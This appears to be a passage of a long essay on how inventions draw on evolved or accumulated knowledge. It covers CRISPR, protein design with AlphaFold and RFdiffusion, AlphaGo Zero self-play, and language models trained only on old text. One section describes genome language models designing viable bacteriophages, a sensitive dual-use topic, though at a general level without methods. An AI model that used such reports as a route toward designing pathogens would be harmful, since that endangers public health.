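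Natural selection produced Taq polymerase, an enzyme that nobody in the 1980s could have designed. But the cycle of heating and cooling in PCR was Mullis's idea, and the bacterium that makes Taq lives at about 70°C and has no use for such a cycle. Biochemists purified Taq in 1976, before PCR was invented. PCR first worked without Taq, but it was laborious until the enzyme made it practical.

With CRISPR, more of the invention came from the organism. A bacterium that survives an attack by a virus can store a short piece of the virus's DNA between repeats in its own DNA. Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* explains that an RNA guide then identifies the invader's genetic code and triggers a Cas enzyme, which often cuts up that code. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their co-workers showed that they could aim one of these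 enzymes, Cas9, at DNA of their choice. They also joined the two RNA molecules it normally needs into one. Within months several teams, including Feng Zhang's, had it working in human cells. MIT News credits Zhang with turning bacterial CRISPR systems into editing tools. The editing also relies on an evolved mechanism, because Cas9 only cuts the DNA and the cell changes the sequence when it repairs the cut.

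A researcher can now aim Cas9 at a new gene by changing about twenty nucleotides in its guide RNA. Earlier editing tools needed a newly engineered protein for every target. Retargeting Cas9 is as fast as Yudkowsky's afternoon of programming because it also builds on something that already existed, in this case a protein that bacteria evolved to cut DNA matching a guide RNA.

Engineers can also change an evolved protein by running their own selection. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold made random mutations in the gene for an enzyme that digests protein, kept the variants that worked best in an industrial solvent, and repeated the process. The final enzyme was 256 times as active in that solvent as the original. They needed little understanding of why the mutations helped, but they had chosen a goal that would not have benefited any bacterium.

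### What related sequences reveal

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually hundreds long and made from twenty kinds, that folds into a particular shape. Related organisms carry slightly different versions of the same protein. An alignment shows these versions one above another, with matching positions in the same column. In the invented alignment below, each letter stands for an amino acid.

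| Relative | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | G | K | A | L | E | V |
| Second | G | K | S | L | E | V |
| Third | G | K | A | L | E | I |
| Fourth | G | K | S | L | E | I |
| Fifth | G | E | A | L | K | V |
| Sixth | G | E | S | L | K | V |
| Seventh | G | E | A | L | K | I |
| Eighth | G | E | S | L | K | I |

Positions 1 and 4 never vary, which suggests that changes there usually do harm. Positions 3 and 6 vary independently of the other positions. But whenever position 2 has K, position 5 has E, and the other way round. K (lysine) carries a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one, so they attract, and the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. A mutation that put K against K would push them apart, and organisms with that mutation would tend to die out unless a second mutation restored the match. The alignment contains only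 sequences from organisms that survived, so the missing combinations may be ones that failed.

Mutual information measures how much one position tells us about another:

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the frequencies of amino acids *a* and *b* at the two positions, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often they occur together. For positions 2 and 5, K with E and E with K each occur in half the relatives, whereas chance would give a quarter. The sum is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit, so knowing one position settles the other. For positions 2 and 3, all four combinations occur a quarter of the time, exactly as chance predicts, and the result is zero.

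Eight relatives would be far too few in practice. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions. If every position were split evenly between two amino acids at random, about 1,300 pairs would match perfectly by luck. Relatives also share ancestors, so a pattern that appears in four of them may have arisen only once. And if position 2 touches 5 and 5 touches 9, then 2 and 9 will vary together without touching. Around 2010, researchers developed statistical methods that consider all the pairs at once and separate direct links from indirect ones. They had enough data to do this because reading DNA had become cheap. According to OpenAI, the cost has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the first human genome, which cost roughly $3 billion.

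### AlphaFold 2 and the language models

DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 used alignments to predict protein shapes so well that it dominated the field's main contest in 2020. Given a sequence, it searched databases for related sequences and lined them up. It kept the alignment in one table and an entry for every pair of positions in another, and used each table to revise the other over 48 rounds. If two positions seemed to vary together in the alignment, the pair table could record that they were probably close. The pair table also had to be geometrically consistent, since two positions that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. A final stage turned the tables into coordinates for the atoms.

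Half of AlphaFold 2's predictions in the CASP14 contest placed the protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. Accuracy fell sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available to align, so the program depended heavily on the patterns that selection had left in those sequences. But it had also learned from some 170,000 structures that people had measured, often after months or years of laboratory work on a single protein.

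The predictions then helped biologists find more tools in nature. Biologists usually look for new CRISPR enzymes by searching for sequences similar to known ones, which fails when related enzymes' sequences have become too different, but a protein's shape tends to change more slowly than its sequence. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Doudna and colleagues used structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 to find Cas13 enzymes that earlier searches had missed.

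Protein language models can do without the alignment. During training, the software hides some of the amino acids in a sequence and the model has to predict them, over many millions of proteins. If it saw enough members of the invented family, it would learn to expect E at position 5 after K at position 2. Engineers can use such a model to judge a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

score = ln *p*(new amino acid) − ln *p*(original amino acid).

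Suppose the model gives E a probability of 0.9 at position 5 and K a probability of 0.01. Replacing E with K then scores about −4.5, a sign that the change will probably do harm. Genome language models work in a similar way on DNA, so they can also learn how genes are arranged and controlled. Evo 2, one such model, was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters.

Both kinds of model learn which sequences have survived, and these may differ from what an engineer wants. A mutation that evolution never favoured might be just right for a detergent or a drug. In that case the model's score is a poor guide, and someone has to test the protein.

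### Sixteen viruses out of three hundred

In September 2025 Samuel King and co-workers reported that genome language models had designed complete, working bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a phage with 5,386 DNA letters and only 11 genes. Some of its genes overlap, so a single change can affect two proteins. The team further trained versions of Evo, a genome language model, on related phages and had them generate whole genomes. They used software to discard unpromising designs and built about 300 of the rest. Sixteen, or about 5%, grew in bacteria. Some of these outcompeted ΦX174, and one used a protein from a distantly related phage to pack its DNA.

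There are about 10³²⁴³ possible sequences of that length, so a success rate of 5% means the models had an enormous amount of information about what works. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger with academic training in phages, argues that most of that information was about this one phage. The post compares the extra training to giving a language model 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of Coleridge's *Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then supplying the opening line and asking for a poem about a man who kills an albatross. In the post's view, this only produces a model that "knows Rime of the Ancient Mariner".

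That fairly describes how narrow the task was, but the models did more than copy. The working phages differed from their closest known relatives by dozens to hundreds of mutations. If one random mutation in five is fatal to such a phage, a genome with 100 random mutations has a 0.8¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving, or about one in five billion. The models must have picked changes that were much safer than random ones and that worked together. Many of these changes had probably already evolved in other phages, in which case the models were recombining evolved parts, as contestants in the MATLAB competitions recombined each other's code. The 5% rate also applies only to variations on a phage that already worked, and nobody knows what it would be for a virus unlike any natural one.

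### Proteins with no ancestor

Some designed proteins are even closer to their natural models. Nover's *CRISPR gets an AI upgrade* describes the startup Profluent's plans to generate new gene editors with AI. The editor Profluent released in 2024 differs from the standard Cas9 at about 400 positions but is still recognisably related to it. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team has designed a DNA-cutting enzyme that doesn't occur in nature. It belongs to the TnpB family, from which the CRISPR enzymes probably evolved.

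Other designed proteins have no natural relatives. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and co-workers built Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold nobody had seen in an organism. They drew the shape first and then had a program find a sequence that would fold into it. When they made the protein, its measured structure closely matched the design. This is strong evidence that designers can create folds that selection hasn't produced. But the program assembled Top7's backbone from short fragments of known proteins, and judged designs partly by which arrangements were common in known proteins.

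Later methods learn from known proteins more directly. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, trained on measured protein structures with random noise added, and learned to remove the noise. It can then generate new protein shapes from pure noise. The group used it to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. About 19% of the designs they tested worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of their earlier method on the same targets.

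The hundredfold gain came mainly from people finding better ways to learn from the examples they had and to reject bad designs before testing them. It can't have come from selection supplying better examples, because the earlier method had also drawn on databases of evolved proteins. Gecko adhesives have a similar history, since geckos existed long before people had the tools to learn from them.

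AI systems can now do much of the designer's work too. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed binders from scratch, and 22% to 35% of its designs worked, depending on the setup, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets and that two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Protein engineers have often needed months for one target. But people had already invented protein design. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* lists "selecting and running protein design tools" among the tasks that another Anthropic model handled alone, and people had built those tools.

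Designing a protein "from scratch" means using no natural protein as the template, but nearly all the structures these design methods rely on are still evolved ones. The methods arguably learn physics from those structures, since a designed chain bends and packs by the same rules as a natural one. Any large collection of folded proteins could in principle serve the same purpose, but evolution was the only source of such a collection, because most random chains of amino acids don't settle into a stable shape. Selection gave designers a huge set of worked examples, which they could use to make proteins that weren't in the set.

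### Who found the enzyme?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in jumbo phages, which have very large genomes. Its central enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search covered 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. About 950 copies of Claude, each working as an agent on part of the task, took 21 hours. Zhang Mengran (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the agents narrowed almost 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and referred the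 case to human reviewers.

The repeats are about 200 letters long, and an extra gene is near them. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the phage makes separate RNA molecules from the repeats during infection. This arrangement looks somewhat like CRISPR, though nobody yet knows what the system does. Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary search software, which looks only for features people have specified beforehand, would have missed it.

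Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes and had shared its work with Claude. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but hadn't published. Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that these were the same genes in the same viruses, and that Claude had access to some of the team's files and messages through Google Drive and Slack. He couldn't say whether any of this had influenced the result.

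Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. CNN's *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mestre calling the result "essentially the same finding", though he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report describes two phases, a search without human intervention and a later analysis that its human authors directed.

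Evolved sequences, other people's knowledge and the searcher's own work could all have contributed to the result, but only the size of the first contribution is beyond dispute. The enzyme, the extra gene and the repeats were all in the phages before anyone looked. Claude certainly used other people's knowledge, even if it used nothing from Copenhagen. Biologists had already collected and sequenced the phages and catalogued the enzyme. They had also discovered CRISPR, which is why a row of repeats next to an enzyme now looks interesting. That leaves the searcher's own work, which was choosing where to look, noticing the repeats and checking whether anyone had described them.

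Yoon and colleagues support Claude's share in the discovery with transcripts in which the agent finds the repeats by examining the DNA. They also identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests that it recognised a pattern instead of recalling a known system. Neither finding fully rules out an influence from training, since earlier learning might have made the model more likely to follow up a clue. The main evidence on that point is Anthropic's own statement about its training data. Still, an independent discovery would be unsurprising because both groups were looking at similar data with CRISPR in mind, much as astronomers with new telescopes independently found sunspots in 1611. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

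Comparing Claude's 21 hours with the Copenhagen team's four years would be misleading, because the team was also trying to understand the system. Some biologists regard this understanding as the real discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a post in which one of them wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Researchers in Japan published the first odd CRISPR repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007.

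## Game programs that learned without human games

Protein designers work from examples that evolution produced, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go without any examples. It began with random moves and played only against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. This is the strongest evidence against the view that fast progress requires accumulated knowledge of the subject. Like a machine, a Go strategy has many parts that must work together, and people had been improving Go strategy for thousands of years.

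### Self-play, step by step

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play, which means learning from games against itself, using a neural network and a search algorithm.

The network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move. It also estimates the outcome on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). At the start its settings are random, so its output is worthless.

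Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined, which the network then evaluates. At every step along the way, the simulation picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*T* / (1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that followed this move in earlier simulations, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times simulations have tried it, *T* is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and *c* controls how much the search explores. The search mostly tries moves that keep leading to good positions, but the term containing *c* makes it try neglected moves too.

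Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds that A tends to lead to bad positions. After 1,600 simulations, it might have tried B 1,200 times and A 300 times. The search then gives B a probability of 75% and A about 19%. These probabilities are usually a better guide to the best move than the network's, because the search has looked ahead.

When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

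(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is the result, *v* is the network's estimate of it, *π* is the search's probability for each move and *p* is the network's. (The full formula also penalises large settings.) In the example, the network becomes more likely to propose B in similar positions. The next search starts from better proposals, so it gives the network better targets. A new version took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

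### Matches against programs with human knowledge

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% right compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, so the human games gave it less than a day's head start.

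That experiment compares self-play with imitation alone, so it doesn't show what human games might add to self-play. A comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closer. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some human-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Because Master differed from Zero in more than one way, the result doesn't prove that human games do harm, but they clearly weren't necessary.

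In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a simplified version called AlphaZero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program built on features that grandmasters had helped design, after four hours of training, and the shogi program Elmo after less than two.

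| Self-taught program | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |

These training times are short partly because the programs ran on many fast computers. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play them. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate games. A person playing ten games a day would take more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. Professionals reach expert level after playing a tiny fraction of that number, with the help of teachers and books.

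AlphaGo Zero still relied on accumulated Go knowledge, but it built up that knowledge itself instead of getting it from people. Each version started from what the previous one had learned.

### Old openings and new ones

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already familiar to Go players. After three hours it greedily captured stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It also found common joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners.

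It later dropped some of these patterns. After 10 hours of training it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours its most frequent joseki was one that professionals often play, but it then switched to a new variation. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* quotes David Silver, who led the project, describing the program's style as distinctly non-human.

The program learned ladders surprisingly late. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. Human beginners learn this early because they can work out from the first few moves how the chase will continue. The Economist says the program took longer because it couldn't extrapolate and had to try new moves semi-randomly. Human insight seems to save a great deal of trial and error here, though the program didn't need it in the end.

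In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered all twelve of the most popular human openings. The 2021 study *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used simple statistical models to predict human chess concepts, such as a threat of checkmate, from the network's internal activity. Many of these concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. But after about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's measure of piece values became harder to predict from the network's later layers, probably because AlphaZero had moved away from the usual way of valuing pieces.

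The overlap suggests that many human openings follow from the rules of the game, and that any good enough search would find them. People have also learned things from AlphaZero that were new to human chess. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games have features that human games lack, and that four top grandmasters studied concepts extracted from the program.

### What the programmers supplied

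DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which treats any mind's abilities as the result of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of the first three. Its programmers, who included the European Go champion Fan Hui, gave it the rules, a way of scoring finished games, and a network that matched the grid of the board. They also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, so every position provided eight training examples.

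AlphaGo Zero inherited very little knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but a great deal of knowledge about how to learn, including search methods, network designs, training procedures and chips.

Its designers' knowledge of search and network design made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. On the Elo scale used to rate Go programs, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network rated highest. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same games. Adopting a design from image recognition added more than 600 points, and using a single network to both propose moves and evaluate positions added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero led Master, whose training had started with human games, by 327 points.

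Marcus is therefore right that the slate wasn't blank, but his objection is weaker against the claim about domain knowledge. Chess positions don't keep their value under rotation, so AlphaZero couldn't rely on rotational symmetry, but it still succeeded in all three games with almost the same settings. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to plan ahead without using the rules in its search, although it still needed a working game to play.

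The boundary between general methods and knowledge of Go isn't sharp, though. Researchers first developed this kind of tree search for computer Go, and Silver had written a doctoral thesis on learning and search in Go. It took people years of work on the game to find methods that needed so little knowledge of it.

### Learning from experience since 2017

Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program for DeepMind in *AlphaGo Zero* and hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding. Three years later, DeepMind made a breakthrough in protein folding with AlphaFold 2, but that program relied on measured protein structures and evolved protein sequences.

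In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI should return to learning for itself. Human data can make a program competent at what people already do, but a new theorem or technology isn't in the data. Rewards based on human judgement have a similar limit, because a program can't get credit for an idea its judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the measured results of an action, such as the strength of a new material.

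They admit that the earlier game-playing programs "did not leap the gap" from closed problems to open-ended ones. Even AlphaProof, their example from mathematics, learned from about 100,000 human proofs before generating millions of its own. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Investors evidently find the argument promising, but the funding isn't evidence that the argument is right.

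Some recent systems described as using no data start from a language model already trained on human text. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write and solve programming puzzles, and checked its answers by running the code. The reward for writing a puzzle was one minus the model's success rate at solving it, so a puzzle solved a quarter of the time gave a reward of 0.75. Puzzles that the model always or never solved gave no reward. The model improved at programming and mathematics without any human-written puzzles.

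But pretraining had already supplied the programming language and much else. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable settings) gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from self-play. A model that specialised in code began 3.6 points behind its general counterpart in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. The code model's gain suggests that self-play drew on inherited knowledge, though the larger models may have gained more because they are better learners.

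In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started from random networks. One network wrote short programs, and another learned to predict their output. The first was rewarded more when its programs pushed the second further in directions where it was already making progress. It soon wrote programs that produced the Fibonacci numbers, which none of 164 million randomly chosen programs did.

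With more computing, the learner got better at predicting text, images, music and speech, although it had trained on none of them. The researchers did use some text and DNA to choose its training settings. Cowsik and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as repetition, from facts about a particular world. Computing can generate the patterns, but a learner can get the facts only through contact with that world. For example, a program couldn't learn from self-play that nardoo contains thiaminase. The networks were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and training on artificial grammars that people had designed worked better for text and code.

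### Where search can replace a stock

Search could replace inherited Go knowledge because Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and every game ends with a clear score. The program could therefore make millions of mistakes without serious consequences and find out how each one affected the result.

Few design problems that people face in practice seem to be like this, though nobody has counted them. The MATLAB contests were, because anyone could run a program and get an exact score. The rolling wheel was too, because a computer could try every setting in turn. Software with thorough tests comes close, but only after someone has decided what it should do. A bakery's website has no final score, because its customers may want something that nobody thought to test.

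Many engineering problems have a clear score but no perfect simulator. Riblets can be scored by how much they reduce drag and a binder by how well it sticks to its target, but designers still have to test both in the real world. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think this difficulty is permanent. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any simulator. An imperfect simulator can still rule out bad designs, but a search that relies on it too heavily will find designs that work only in the simulation.

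Watt also had a clear measure of success, the amount of water an engine raised per bushel of coal. But he had no simulator, so each trial meant building or altering a real engine. At one trial a day, 4.9 million trials would have taken him more than 13,000 years.

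## Language models trained on the human written record

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, whereas language models begin with as much human writing as their makers can collect. During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's settings to reduce

−Σ log *p*(next token, given the text so far),

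which is small if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that people actually wrote. Nobody marks which passages contain facts or methods. But a model will predict the end of a sentence about nardoo and thiaminase better if its settings store the link between them, and it will predict the last line of a long division better if they store something like the method.

Language models partly escape what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge, because a single model can train on the published work of every field, and each copy has everything the original learned.

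### What people didn't write down

Pretraining works best for knowledge that somebody wrote out in full, such as a theorem with its proof or a program that runs. It captures much less of the skill that people have but can't explain. Hadza bow makers could explain only some of the trade-offs in their bows, so even a complete transcript of their interviews would leave out part of what they can do. The written accounts of how the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo conflict, and a model trained on them learns the conflicting versions.

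Failed attempts are scarce in the record because people mostly publish what worked. A model trained on finished papers is much like the chains in the totem-pole experiment, which inherited discoveries but no list of failures. But online forums and the version histories of programs contain plenty of mistakes along with their corrections.

Text is also a poor substitute for physical practice. A knapper can learn from a book to look for a suitable angle at the edge of the core, but has to learn by practice how hard to hit it.

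Later stages of training fill some of these gaps. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers, which adds judgements that nobody had written down. Companies can also train models on problems with checkable answers, so that the models learn from their own failures, much as game programs do in self-play.

### Models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are mainly a new way for people to use what other people know. They compare the models to writing, print and markets. A market price summarises scattered information, so a buyer can respond to a shortage of copper without knowing which mine has closed. A language model summarises an enormous body of writing, also losing some detail, and lets people rearrange the contents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing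 indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the chatbot's answers. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, describes the models on his website as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

On this view, a model holds a very large stock of knowledge but adds nothing of its own. New knowledge comes from people, who can observe the world, revise their beliefs and choose new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," Farrell and colleagues write. They expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training text and least accurate in new ones. They argue that making models larger won't turn them into intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the argument in a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a "category error" to see large models as early versions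 of agents with motives of their own.

But Farrell and colleagues also suggest that models could find patterns across human writing that no person has noticed. If one did, it would be hard to say that all the innovation had come from people. So their disagreement with those who think models now add to the stock of cultural knowledge is partly about how often this happens and how much human guidance the models need.

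### Imitation and innovation

Gopnik had earlier tested the distinction with two other psychologists, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They asked children, adults and language models how to do a familiar job without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people usually keep with a compass, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults mostly picked the teapot. The models of the time were good at identifying which objects belong together, but worse than people at choosing the one that would work. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik concluded that models could imitate well but had trouble innovating.

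Those models are now several generations old. Asking a current model the same questions would prove little, because they have been in print for years and it might have learned the answers from the paper. A better test is to ask for something nobody has written down.

Even then, it can be hard to tell a discovery from a successful literature search. *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 OpenAI claimed its model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print. This was useful, but it was the kind of retrieval Shalizi describes. In May 2026 Bloom helped verify that another OpenAI model had found a real counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart.

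### Models with no text after 1913

Researchers can also study what a model does without the later part of accumulated human knowledge. Several groups have done this by training models from scratch on old text, because telling a modern model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study in which that instruction still left a 52% gap between the model's behaviour and real ignorance.

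*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on a corpus of about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and court proceedings. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 900 years to read it all.

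*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on no text from after 1930. Willison puts its corpus at 260 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946.

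Keeping later information out of the training texts is difficult. Libraries stamp and catalogue old books, and the scans pick up modern notes. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google". Talkie could name the American president of 1936. Luo and colleagues removed stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their texts, but some later material remained because the library dated long-running journals by their first volume. They traced the model's information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes.

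Teaching the model to answer questions can also bring in later knowledge. Researchers usually train it on answers written by a modern model, and those answers contain modern vocabulary and attitudes. Luo and colleagues instead took answers from old documents and accepted an answer only if every word appeared in the source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

They then checked for leaks in two ways. One was to measure how much the description of a historical event surprised the model, in bits per byte:

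surprise = −log₂ *p*(description) / length in bytes.

A model's surprise at the description of an event is measured in bits per byte, so a 60-byte description scores 1 if the model assigns it a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and 1.5 if the probability is 2⁻⁹⁰. For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around their cut-off dates and stayed higher for later events. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed a roughly level surprise throughout.

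The other check was to ask the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of events before its cut-off and 0.1% of those after it. Ignoring the year, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The figures for later events are low partly because the model recalls few events even from before its cut-off. If it recalls the later events in its corpus as often as the earlier ones, the looser figures suggest that the corpus covered about 3% of the later events.

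### Which later ideas could they reach?

So far, these models have mostly shown what people in their period would have expected. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that in Talkie's answers, a second world war is doubtful and 2026 is a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

A much harder test would be whether a model trained only on text from before 1915, when Einstein published his general theory of relativity, could work out the theory itself. Luo and colleagues mention this kind of "Einstein test" as a possible use for such models, but report no model that has passed it.

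We couldn't conclude much yet if the models failed the test, because they are weak. TypewriterLM got 27.9% right on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. We wouldn't expect a person who knew so little physics to discover relativity, even with access to the whole Harvard library.

But some of the weakness comes from the tests. In one, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. Luo and colleagues removed scenes that required modern knowledge, then had Claude rewrite some of the rest in older prose.

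| Model | Latest text | Modern wording, % right | Older wording, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

With modern wording, Qwen3-4B led Talkie by 15 points, but with older wording it led by less than 2. Most of its advantage on this test therefore came from familiarity with the language of the questions. Qwen3-4B has less than a third as many parameters as Talkie, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model of the same size would gain from a century of extra text.

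### New mathematics from an old stock

Mathematics is a better place to look for innovation by current models, because a proof or counterexample can be new and still easy to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials, which sends each point to another point, can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much the map stretches space near a point. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that mathematicians could check the answer but that AI gives them the "how" without the "why".

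Some of the new results build on one person's earlier work. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but he couldn't prove that it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model proved that in 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts from his paper and goes further with techniques that were "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two neighbouring fields. This is good evidence for the cultural account, because the techniques were already in the stock of human knowledge but nobody had put them together.

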